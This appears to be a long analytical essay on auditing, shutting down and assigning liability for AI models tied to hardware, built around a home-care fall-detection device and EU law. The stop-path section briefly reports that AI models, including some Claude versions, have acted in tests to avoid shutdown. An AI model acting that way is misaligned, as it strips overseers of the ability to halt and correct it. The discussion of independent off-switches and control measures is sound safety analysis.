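| Step | Model on GPUs | Digital chip with the weights built in | Analog device trained on its own imperfections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | Yes, from the file | Yes, from the file behind the chip's design | Partly. Instruments may measure the settings, but the settings' effect depends on unknown defects |
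| Read activations | Yes. Software can save any of them | All of them in a simulation. On the chip, only those in readable memory | Only at points the designers made accessible, and measuring can disturb the circuit |
| Change activations | Yes, exactly and repeatably | Yes in a simulation. On the chip, only through rewritable memory | Roughly, by adding a signal where the circuit allows it |
| Run many copies | Yes, on any suitable machine | Yes, on more chips of the same design or in a simulation | No. Every other device has different defects |

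An auditor loses very little with a digital chip like Taalas' HC1 if the manufacturer shares the compressed weights and number format. The auditor can then simulate the chip on an ordinary computer and do everything there that is possible with a model on a GPU. Without this information, the auditor has only the published model, which differs slightly from the one on the chip. The obstacle is secrecy, which a contract or law could remove by requiring disclosure.

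For the analog device, even simple tests are slow. If each recording lasts 30 seconds, playing 3,000 of them to one device takes 25 hours, while 100 copies of an ordinary model would finish in 15 minutes. The tests might also change the device if it is still learning from what it hears, since 3,000 recordings in two days could teach it that falls are an everyday noise. The company would have to switch off the learning first, and if it couldn't, the auditor could not restore the device to its earlier state.

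Most analog chips under development would be easier to audit than a system whose parts cannot be examined separately, because the auditor can study the digital file their weights come from.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

An auditor who can't obtain a usable file might hope to work out what a device does by examining its hardware. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried this on a chip that engineers already understand completely, to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to the right explanation.

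The chip was the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, far more than anyone can measure in a brain.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow to play them, so they only started each game. They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked which games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others kept all three games from starting. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 or so kept only one or two from starting.

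Some transistors were necessary only for Donkey Kong because they do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, which that game happened to need while starting and the others didn't. A neuroscientist who found brain cells that were necessary for only one task might wrongly conclude that they were specialised for it.

The other methods gave a mix of true, false and unhelpful results. A few transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, but none of those that Jonas and Kording examined had a direct role in setting it. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. Another method checked whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers in use, affect the accumulator, which holds the results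 of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

The most successful analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip runs a program.

The methods were misleading partly because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the methods lacked a theory of how structure relates to function. For example, someone who doesn't know what an adder is can disable every transistor in it without discovering that it adds.

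A part's effect can also change from one moment to the next. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) describes an experiment that disturbed the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time. The effect of transistor 452 on the others depended on when it was disturbed, so a measurement that was correct at one moment could be wrong a little later.

An auditor could easily make the Donkey Kong mistake with the analog home-care device. Suppose disabling one component makes the device miss falls, while it still responds to calls for help. The auditor might conclude that the component detects falls, when it only amplifies low-pitched sounds, such as the thud most falls make. Without it, the device would also miss calls for help in a deep voice, but an auditor who thought the component was a fall detector would not think to test for that. Thompson's study of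 his evolved circuit had a similar limit, since freezing the cells showed which ones the circuit needed but not how they worked.

Jonas and Kording's study of the 6502 processor doesn't rule out learning a device's function from its hardware. They caution against generalising from processors to brains, and the same caution applies to AI chips. An HC1's wiring contains its model, while the 6502 loads its games from outside the chip, so the wiring determines more of what an HC1 does. But a complete map of that wiring would give an auditor only the model's weights, and the auditor would still have to work out what they do together.

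### Changing a model on purpose

One reply is that researchers have better methods for artificial neural networks. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes these networks as a better test bed than a simulated microprocessor because they resemble brains more closely and researchers can still observe and change everything in them. Researchers would use an analysis to form a hypothesis about how the network works, then predict the result of a new experiment and run it. If the prediction fails, the analysis has produced a convincing but false explanation.

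The reply is only partly right, because Jonas and Kording could also observe and change everything in their chip. How specific the change is matters more. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares removing part of a network with damaging part of a brain. The input, the output and whether the part is intact are enough to describe such an experiment, so its result can support only a simple claim, such as that the part matters. Researchers can also run a more precise test by replacing a set of activations with those from another input.

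In the home-care model, an auditor might suspect that certain activations in the tenth layer represent a fall. The auditor plays a recording of a fall and saves those activations, then plays a recording of a dropped pan and replaces the same activations with the saved ones. If the model now calls for help, the activations probably carry the information that someone has fallen. The auditor checks this by inserting activations from a different dropped pan, which should change nothing. Disabling the activations would distinguish a fall detector from an amplifier less clearly.

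These methods also have limits. Lindsay cites studies of artificial networks in which units that responded strongly to one thing were less important than neuroscientists would have expected, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. Casper and colleagues consider thorough analysis of large models an unsolved problem. Replacing activations also requires the auditor to save and restore many exact values, which is easy in software but probably impossible in an analog device without many built-in connections.

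### Auditing a copy

The company could instead offer the auditor a digital copy of the device, such as a simulation or a successor that has learned to imitate it. The argument for accepting this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An auditor examined the copy and found that it has a certain property, such as never ignoring a call for help.
2. The copy behaves like the device.
3. Therefore the device has the property too.

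The second premise needs a test of its own. Suppose the auditor gives the same 3,000 randomly chosen prompts to a copy and to the original, and finds no difference. If the two would differ on a share p of all prompts, the chance of seeing no difference in 3,000 is

(1 − p)^3000.

The chance of finding no difference is 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent, and lower when p is larger. The 95 percent upper bound on p is therefore about 0.1 percent, or roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.

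For a service that gives 10 million answers a day, that bound allows up to 10,000 of them to differ. Most of the differences might be harmless, but the test doesn't show which ones are. Lowering the bound to one differing answer a day would take about 30 million prompts. Under the original bound, a single home-care device that judges 500 sounds a day could differ from its copy once every two days.

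The bound also holds only if the prompts are a random sample of real use, but auditors often care most about rare situations. Suppose one sound in 10,000 is a fall with the television on. A random sample of 3,000 recordings has a 74 percent chance of containing none. In that case, the copy could respond to all such falls and the device to none, and the two would still pass as identical. The auditor can test 3,000 recordings of such falls, but only if they have thought of that situation.

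An analog device makes the comparison harder because its output can change when the same recording is replayed. If its output changes on 2 percent of recordings, then even a perfect copy with the same noise would differ from it on about 60 of 3,000 recordings. Chance typically moves that number up or down by about 8. A real difference of 0.1 percent would add about 3 disagreements, too few to distinguish from noise. The auditor could play each recording many times to average out the noise, but this might take weeks on a single device.

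A copy that gives the same answers as a device may reach them in a different way. A simulation of a digital chip carries out the same calculations as the chip, so what an auditor learns from the simulation's activations should also apply to the chip. But a successor trained on the device's answers has its own weights and internal structure. An auditor might find activations in the successor that represent a fall, but the device may have nothing corresponding to them.

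This matters most for abilities that don't normally appear. Casper and colleagues recommend training a model further to see whether it regains harmful abilities that its developer tried to remove. A successor may never have acquired such an ability, because none of its training examples required it. The successor could then pass the audit even though the original still had the ability.

### Why the weights file is not the running system

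Even with an ordinary model, examining the weights file is not the same as examining the running system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for wrongly treating an examination of one part as enough to judge the whole. One way this can happen is that an auditor tests a different configuration from the one customers use. The weights may be identical, but the company may have changed the standing instructions, a filter or the tools the model can use.

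The layers below the model, such as the compiler and the numerical routines, can also change its behaviour. The compiler bug that affected Claude on Google's chips did this, and inspecting the weights would not have revealed it.

Memory can also fail. If a fault flips the last bit of a BF16 weight of 0.15, the weight changes by about 0.001, which will rarely matter. If it flips the highest bit of the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, the weight becomes about 5 × 10³⁷. The file on disk is still correct, and an attestation report from before the fault would still match it. Many servers have memory that corrects single flipped bits, but a cheap household device may not. Someone could also change any of these layers deliberately, so an auditor needs to know where the whole stack came from.

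Tests of the running system cover all the layers together. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and describes the results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The results are faithful only for the inputs the auditor tried, and only if customers use the same configuration. An audit needs both white-box tests of the file, which can find problems that the auditor's questions would miss, and black-box tests of the deployed machine, which can find faults that aren't in the file. The company should repeat the black-box tests after every significant change. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

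The analog home-care device has no separate weights file that could differ from the running system. This helps the auditor, because every test is done on the device the resident depends on. But the results apply only to that device, so each of the company's other customers would need their own device audited.

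## Shutting down a unified system

An auditor who finds that the home-care device misses falls may recommend shutting it down. That could mean any of four things:

- halting a process, so that the model stops computing while the machine stays on
- cutting power to a machine
- withdrawing every copy of the model, so that none is in use anywhere
- destroying what the system learned, so that nobody can bring it back.

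On ordinary servers, stopping a model, shutting down its hardware and deleting its weights are separate steps. An engineer can halt a chatbot while its server keeps running other programs, and a company can withdraw a model from all its servers but keep the weights in an archive. Whether one step causes another depends on how closely the model is tied to its hardware.

| Question | Portable model | Fixed model | Inseparable system |
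|---|---|---|---|
| Does cutting the power halt the process? | Yes, on that machine, but the service may restart it on another | Yes, on that chip | Yes |
| Does cutting the power withdraw every copy? | No | No. Other chips of the same design keep running | Yes, while the power stays off |
| Does cutting the power destroy what the system learned? | No. The weights are on a disk | No. The weights are in the wiring | Only if its memory needs power |
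| Does withdrawing every copy destroy what the system learned? | Not if someone keeps the file | Not if someone keeps the file or a chip | Not if someone keeps the device and its memory intact |
| Does destroying the machine destroy what the system learned? | Only if it held the last copy | Only if no file or other chip survives | Yes, unless a successor has already learned it |

The middle column applies to a model whose weights are wired into a chip. A model that encryption locks to one device is like a portable model if the developer kept the original weights. Otherwise, it is like an inseparable one.

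Switching off a machine may not stop a portable model, because other machines can run the same weights. If an AI system is inseparable from its hardware, destroying that hardware may go too far, because nobody can reverse it.

Scrapping a unified system also destroys evidence. Suppose the home-care device fails to respond to a fall, the resident lies on the floor all night, and the family wants to know why. If the device ran an ordinary model, an investigator could load the same weights on another machine and replay the recording, even if the device had been scrapped. If the model and chip are inseparable, the investigator needs the original device to test how it responds to the recording. If the company recycles that device and sends the family a new one, it destroys the main evidence about its own product.

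A chip with a fixed model is less of a problem, as long as the design file survives. Without the file, engineers might learn little about the model even from an intact chip. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), which discusses building very large neural networks directly into hardware, predicts that reverse engineering at microscopic scale will be practically impossible.

### What survives a loss of power

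Whether a device keeps what it has learned without power is a separate question from whether anyone can copy it. When an ordinary server shuts down, it loses its working copy of the weights and reloads them from disk when it restarts. It also loses the intermediate results of any conversation in progress, which an investigator might have wanted. Taalas' HC1 keeps its wired weights but loses any adapter in its rewritable memory, which the operator has to reload.

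Analog devices vary more in how well they keep their settings without power. Memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, can keep theirs. But a device could instead store each setting as an electric charge, which leaks away unless the circuit refreshes it. If the charge halves every ten minutes, a one-minute interruption leaves 93 percent of it, and a three-hour power cut leaves less than a hundred-thousandth.

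If the home-care device worked this way, cutting its power for an afternoon would erase two years of learning, and so would a storm that brought down a power line. The company would probably add a backup battery, which would make the device harder to switch off.

An investigator who doesn't know how a device stores its settings should stop it without cutting the power, if that is safe. A tester can find out how long the settings last without power by switching a device off for longer and longer periods and comparing its behaviour before and after. The test should use a device that hasn't yet learned anything its owner needs.

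### Keeping retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic calls this a small and low-cost step. It still retires models because keeping them available to the public costs much more, and the total cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

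A retired model can remain available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but left it available to paying users of its chat service, and to others on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Only a separable system can be preserved this way. The weights of a seven-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take up 14 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary memory card. To preserve an inseparable system, a company would have to keep the device itself in working order. If 10,000 customers each had an analog home-care device that had learned the sounds of their flat, the company would need to store 10,000 different devices and stop their components from ageing.

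Even if a model is portable, its weights alone may not restore its exact old behaviour, because a future server may round numbers differently. A company that might have to reproduce a particular answer should also archive the inference stack and the standing instructions.

Anthropic's reasons for the commitment include its users' attachment to particular models, research on past models and, most speculatively, the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences about their own retirement. If that last concern is valid, it applies more strongly to a device that nobody can restore.

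### The stop path

The stop path is the chain of components that a halt command must pass through. On an ordinary server, an operator sends the command over the network, and the operating system stops allocating processor time to the model, which is not part of the stop path.

That changes if the model does the operating system's work or manages the power supply. The model then has to interpret the command to halt, and the fault that made someone want to stop it may also make it misinterpret the command. In a learned desktop like NeuralOS, clicking "shut down" might only make the network draw a blank screen. The ordinary operating system underneath can still halt NeuralOS, but a system without that layer would need another way to stop.

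In tests, AI models have sometimes acted to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic acknowledges that some versions of Claude have done this. Routing the stop command through the model is a bad idea even without such behaviour, because software can freeze.

If a stop path has n components and component i works with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, the whole path works with probability

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

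If a shutdown path needs five components that each work 99 percent of the time, about one attempt in 20 fails. Adding a second path, a separate switch that also works 99 percent of the time, reduces this to about one in 2,000, assuming the two paths share nothing. If both rely on the same relay, and the model controls that relay, the second path adds very little reliability.

Cutting the power is a very direct way to stop an AI system, but it isn't always simple. In a data centre, someone has to cut both the main and backup power supplies, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out. An outsider could check the result by measuring how much power the building draws. Cutting all the power also stops everything else in the building, so the same report recommends keeping important non-AI computing elsewhere.

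### The home-care device with and without a switch

Suppose the home-care device begins to mistake the television for cries for help and calls an ambulance every twenty minutes.

In a version with no independent switch, the model manages the microphone, the phone connection and the battery. The resident shouts "stop", and the model classifies this as another cry for help. The button on top of the device only sends a request to the same software. Unplugging the device doesn't turn it off, because it switches to the battery, which is sealed inside the case. The company can send a command over the internet, but that also works only if the model acts on it, so the calls continue until the battery runs down.

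In a better version, a sliding switch on the side physically disconnects the phone module from the main chip, whatever the model is doing. The model keeps running with its memory intact, so the company can find out later what went wrong. Another switch, under a cover, disconnects the battery, for use in cases such as overheating.

However, the sliding switch creates a new danger because a resident who falls the next morning can no longer get help. The switch should also connect the phone module to a simple circuit with its own battery and a pull cord that calls a neighbour. A pull cord can't detect a fall, so the circuit should also send the family a message that the device has stopped listening.

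### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers have dealt with this problem in industrial machinery for decades. The standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, explains in a guide to safe motor controls. The last column of the table applies them to a robot arm holding a heavy crate.

| Stop category | What happens | The robot arm |
|---|---|---|
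| 0 | The moving parts lose power immediately | It coasts to a stop and may drop the crate |
| 1 | The machine makes a controlled stop and then loses power | It stops in an orderly way, but needs a brake to hold the crate afterwards |
| 2 | The machine makes a controlled stop and keeps its power | It stops, and its motors hold the crate |

The standard covers only machines that are not portable by hand while working (IEC, 2016), so it wouldn't cover a small device on a shelf. Its stop categories are still useful for such a device. They concern power to the moving parts rather than to the computer. Disconnecting the home-care device's phone module is similar to a category 0 stop because the device can no longer act, although the model is still computing.

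An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends by cutting power to the motors. It must be available at all times and override every other function. It stays in force until someone resets it, and resetting it must not restart the machine. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a halt that the model cannot override or cancel.

According to DGUV, engineers normally assume that a machine without power is safe, but there are important exceptions. When the power fails, a load on a vertical axis can drop, and heavy rollers can keep turning and endanger anyone working near the gap between them. The usual remedy is a mechanical brake held open by power. If the power fails for any reason, springs close the brake.

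A moving vehicle is another exception. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 60 metres with nobody steering in the two seconds after its driving system loses power. If it slows by 3 metres per second every second, it needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop, and something has to steer the whole way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) therefore discusses passing tasks such as driving to specialised backup systems after a shutdown.

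In medicine, the safe way to shut down a system depends on the device. If an AI system adjusts a ventilator that breathes for a patient, cutting the power could kill the patient within minutes. It would be safer to stop the adjustments and return the ventilator to fixed settings chosen by a doctor. But if an insulin pump is delivering far too much, stopping it immediately is usually right, although the patient will need insulin from another source within hours.

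### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people overseeing such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". This duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

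The stop requirement in Article 14 concerns halting a process, not withdrawing a model or destroying what it learned. It doesn't require the provider to cut the power, which is sensible because a ventilator without power is not in a safe state. If the home-care device counted as high-risk, the sliding switch with the pull cord would probably satisfy the rule better than a switch that turned everything off.

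Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a way to stop the system that bypasses the model, but it does require that people can oversee the system effectively. A button that only asks the model to stop would be hard to defend under that standard. A stop button is also not enough by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it and the authority to intervene, as well as a means of changing the outcome.

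A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the system. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a bill under which a developer carrying out a full shutdown must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

### Is one object easier to control?

The best argument for binding a model tightly to its hardware is that it leaves only one object to switch off. A portable model is hard to withdraw because it can be copied. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that an off switch might become infeasible once a sufficiently dangerous model is publicly released. When thousands of people have the file, no company or government can be sure of finding every copy. If the model can't be separated from its device, a thief gets only that device, and the owner will notice that it is missing.

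This argument works only for the inseparable reading. Collecting every HC1 in the world would not withdraw its model, because anyone can download it. A supplier who claims its product is easier to control because the model and chip are one system must first show that no usable copy of the model exists elsewhere.

If a device's AI and hardware are inseparable, each device needs its own audit. A fault in one of 10,000 home-care devices may therefore force the company to halt all of them, including many that work properly.

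Tight binding also makes people slower to use the switch. Suppose H is the harm from leaving a faulty device running, C is the cost of stopping a healthy one, and p is the probability that the device is faulty. Stopping it is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + H).

Suppose H is 99. If a false alarm only means a restart, C might be 1, and the company should stop the device as soon as it thinks a fault is 1 percent likely. If stopping the device would erase two years of learning, C might be 33, and the threshold rises to 25 percent. The company could then rationally leave a device running despite a 20 percent chance of a dangerous fault. A switch that halts the device without cutting its power would prevent most of that loss.

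*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the control into the chip without tying the model to it. Thousands of small security blocks would be spread across an AI chip, each controlling an essential part of the chip's logic. Each block holds an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. To increase it, the block generates a random number, and an outside authority returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The allowance falls with each operation, and when it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

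Petrie's design is a dead man's switch, which halts the system unless someone keeps authorising it. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded building. An attacker would have to disable most of the switch's blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip like Nvidia's H100. The switch operates independently of the model and can halt whatever model the chip is running, so it gives much of the promised control without requiring the model and hardware to form a single system.

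This design has drawbacks. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), off-switches of this kind are still largely theoretical, new chips take years to design, and replacing the old ones takes even longer. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that stopping a whole chip is often too drastic because it also stops other work on the same system, and proposes slowing the chip instead. If someone destroyed all the keys that sign the licences, every chip would stop permanently. Unlike an ordinary model, one that is inseparable from its chips could not be moved to others, so it would be lost.

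A dead man's switch would also be a poor choice for the home-care device unless a backup took over, because a long internet failure would stop it from listening. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would cover most failures.

Tight binding therefore helps mainly with withdrawal, and only if no other copy exists. An independent switch matters more for halting, and a company can fit one to a portable system just as easily. The company could also reduce the loss from a false alarm by regularly training a successor on the device's answers, but it would then have more than one object to switch off.

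## Who is responsible when the parts cannot be told apart

Stopping a faulty device prevents further harm, but someone still has to pay for the harm it has already done. Suppose the home-care company bought its device's model from one firm and its chip from another. The model computes in FP16, a 16-bit number format that becomes less precise for numbers below about 0.00006. The chip rounds all such numbers to zero, as some real chips do to save circuitry, and its maker discloses this in the data sheet. The model's developer promised that the model would detect 90 percent of falls in FP16, and it did so on every chip the developer tried. But when the television is on, the model represents the thud of a fall by numbers in this range, which this chip rounds to zero. The device therefore misses the resident's fall, and the resident lies on the floor all night with a broken hip.

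Each part meets its own specification. The same model on another chip would have called for help, and so would another model on this chip. The fault arises only when this model runs on this chip, as in the matched case of the two-by-two example.

Between 1985 and 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported in 1993 that an older machine, the Therac-20, contained one of the same software errors. On that machine, the error only blew fuses, because separate circuits prevented an overdose. The Therac-25 relied on its software for that protection, so the same error led to fatal overdoses.

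### Would the harm have happened without this part?

Courts often begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without a party's contribution. In the home-care case, the system would have detected the fall with a different model, with the same model on a different chip, if the company had chosen another combination, or if the compiler had used a number format with a wider range. The harm therefore depended on every supplier's contribution, so this test gives no reason to hold one more responsible than another.

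The answer also depends on what replaces the part that is removed. Without any chip, the device would have been silent and the resident would still have spent the night on the floor. The useful comparison is with a working chip running the same model. If the model and chip are inseparable, nobody can make that comparison, because no other chip can run the model.

The same question can also clear every supplier. Suppose the model ignores all thuds, and the chip independently loses the microphone signal. Replacing either part alone would not have helped the resident, so each supplier can truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway.

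### Dividing the damages

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 for dividing what a group produces together, and it can also divide a loss. One starts with sound parts only, swaps in the actual parts one party at a time, and notes how much the harm rises at each step. Each party's share of the loss is the average rise when its parts are swapped in, taken over all possible orders.

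If the damages for the broken hip and the night on the floor are €100,000, there are two orders to consider.

| Order | Rise when the model comes in | Rise when the chip comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | €0 | €100,000 |
| Chip first | €100,000 | €0 |
| Average | €50,000 | €50,000 |

Neither part does any harm alone, and together they cause all of it, so each supplier's share is half. For n parties, the share of party i is

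φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that does not include i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The method also works when either fault alone would have caused the full €100,000 of harm. Whichever part comes first then adds €100,000 and the other adds nothing, so the shares are again equal. If the chip alone would have caused €20,000 of harm, the model alone none, and both together €100,000, the chip's share is €60,000 and the model's is €40,000. A part that never affects the harm, such as the device's clock display, has a share of zero.

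However, the result depends on how one counts the parties. If the home-care company's decision to combine the parts is a third contribution, and all three were necessary for the harm, each party owes a third. If the model developer and the chip maker then merge without changing the device, there are only two parties, and the merged firm owes half instead of the two thirds that the separate firms owed together.

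Shapley's method also ignores what each party knew. The chip maker had disclosed how its chip rounds small numbers, while the developer had not mentioned that its model depended on them. Many people would therefore think the developer should pay more.

Joint and several liability determines whom the injured person can sue. The resident can claim the whole €100,000 from any liable party, which must then recover the others' shares. If both suppliers are liable and the chip maker is bankrupt, a strict half-and-half division leaves the resident €50,000 short, whereas under joint and several liability the developer bears that loss. A legal system could use both rules, applying joint and several liability to the resident's claim and then a Shapley division among the suppliers.

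### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Assigning responsibility among many contributors was already difficult before AI. In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm that computers cause. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* lists them as many hands, bugs, the computer as a scapegoat, and ownership without liability, and applies them to the radiotherapy machine. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits the barriers for machine learning and describes many hands as the problem of attributing moral responsibility when several moral actors caused an outcome.

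Reinhart, in *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, distinguishes the problem of many hands from the problem of many causes, in which a complicated project does harm through a combination of factors that nobody anticipated. The home-care fault involves both. If a single engineer had built the model, the chip and the device, the combination might still have surprised her, but it would have been clear whom to ask about it.

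The one-individual reading could make the scapegoat problem worse. If the company persuades people that the device is a single being that decided not to call for help, they may pay less attention to the company's decision to sell it untested. The device has no money, so blaming it would leave the resident without compensation.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers of learning machines cannot in principle predict how the machines will behave, and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for what they do. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover them. An analog home-care device that has spent two years learning the sounds of one flat fits his description well, because its maker may have no way to find out what it has learned.

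Matthias's conclusion seems too strong for liability. A dog's owner can be responsible for letting the dog run loose without being able to predict each bite. Similarly, the home-care company can know that some devices will miss falls, measure roughly how often, and decide whether to sell them, even if it can't predict which falls they will miss. Matthias may still be right about blame. If the company tested carefully and the fault was extremely hard to find, perhaps nobody deserves blame for that night, but the resident still needs money for her care.

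One reply to both problems is that whoever combines the parts and sells the system should be responsible for all of it. That party chose the pairing and may be the only one that could have tested the parts together. It can also insure against accidents and include the cost in the price.

The main objection to making the seller liable is that it may be small and its suppliers large and secretive. A company with twenty employees can hardly force a chip maker to reveal how its chips do arithmetic. Liability is fairer if the law also gives the seller a right to the information it needs.

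### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives sellers some rights of this kind. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, begins with the words "machine-based". According to recital 12, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, this means only that AI systems run on machines. That is also true of a portable model on rented servers, so the wording doesn't support the claim that an AI system and its hardware form a single system.

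Recital 97 of the EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems: a model is an essential component of a system, but it needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a developer probably could not escape them by having the model hardwired into a chip.

The company that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it under its own name is the provider and has most of the duties. The home-care company would therefore be the provider even if it had bought every part.

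The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out how these duties can pass to another firm in the supply chain when a system is high-risk. Another firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. If the AI is a safety component of certain regulated products and carries the product manufacturer's name, that manufacturer counts as the provider.

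Article 25(4) is the most useful rule for the fault in the home-care device. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. Such an agreement could require the developer to state what arithmetic its model needs and the chip maker to state how the chip handles very small numbers. Someone comparing the two statements might have found the fault before the device went on sale. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

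These duties will not apply for some time, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. If the home-care device is high-risk at all, its date depends on which group it belongs to.

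### The EU's new product liability rules

The AI Act regulates how companies make and sell AI systems. The resident would claim compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not the cost of the defective product itself.

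The adopted text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly includes software, and its recitals treat software as a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. A model wired into a chip is also covered because the chip is a physical product. Information and mere source code are not products, so a court may have to decide whether a file of weights on its own is software or information.

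A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a product is meant to prevent harm, a court must consider whether it failed to do so, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. The home-care device is meant to listen for emergencies, so missing a loud fall is strong evidence of a defect, even if the specifications of its parts allowed the miss. The manufacturer is liable for the whole device, including any defective component it chose to build in.

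A component maker is liable only if its component is defective and made the product defective. In the home-care case, the chip maker would probably argue that its chip did what the data sheet specified. It could also escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the device or from the company's instructions. But meeting its own specification isn't a complete defence, because the safety a component must offer also depends on other products that people can be expected to use with it. If the chip maker had advertised its chip for medical alarms and never mentioned the rounding, its position would be much weaker.

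If several parties are liable, each can be liable for the full amount. The one that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law. A company cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract, but it can agree not to seek a contribution from a small or very small software firm that supplied a defective component.

Free software is another exception. If the home-care company used a free model that volunteers had published outside any business, the company could be liable for the model's defects, but the volunteers would not be.

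### Proving a defect that nobody can locate

The resident normally has to prove that the device was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She would need an expert and access to the model to prove this by explaining how FP16 represents small numbers. The directive makes her task easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the device was defective. The court also presumes this after an obvious malfunction.

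Another rule applies when a case is so technical that the resident still faces excessive difficulties in proving it after disclosure. She then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused the harm, depending on which she finds hard to prove. The court must then presume that point, and the company can try to disprove it. According to the recitals, she does not have to explain the AI system's particular characteristics to show that these difficulties exist.

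She could, for example, have someone play ten recordings of falls to the device with the television on. If it missed eight, that would be good evidence of a defect, and nobody would have to show whether the model or the chip caused it. The test works equally well on an inseparable device, as long as nobody has scrapped it or changed how it behaves. Being unable to tell the parts apart is therefore a much smaller problem for the injured person than for the companies, which have to agree on how much each should pay.

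The company may also have a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although member states can restrict this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. The fault in the home-care device would probably not qualify, because playing recordings with a television in the room would have revealed it. An analog device that began to miss falls after two years of learning would be a harder case. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable, which is almost the opposite of Matthias's conclusion.

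The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which meant that neither directive covered products first sold on 9 December, since the old one covers only earlier products. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

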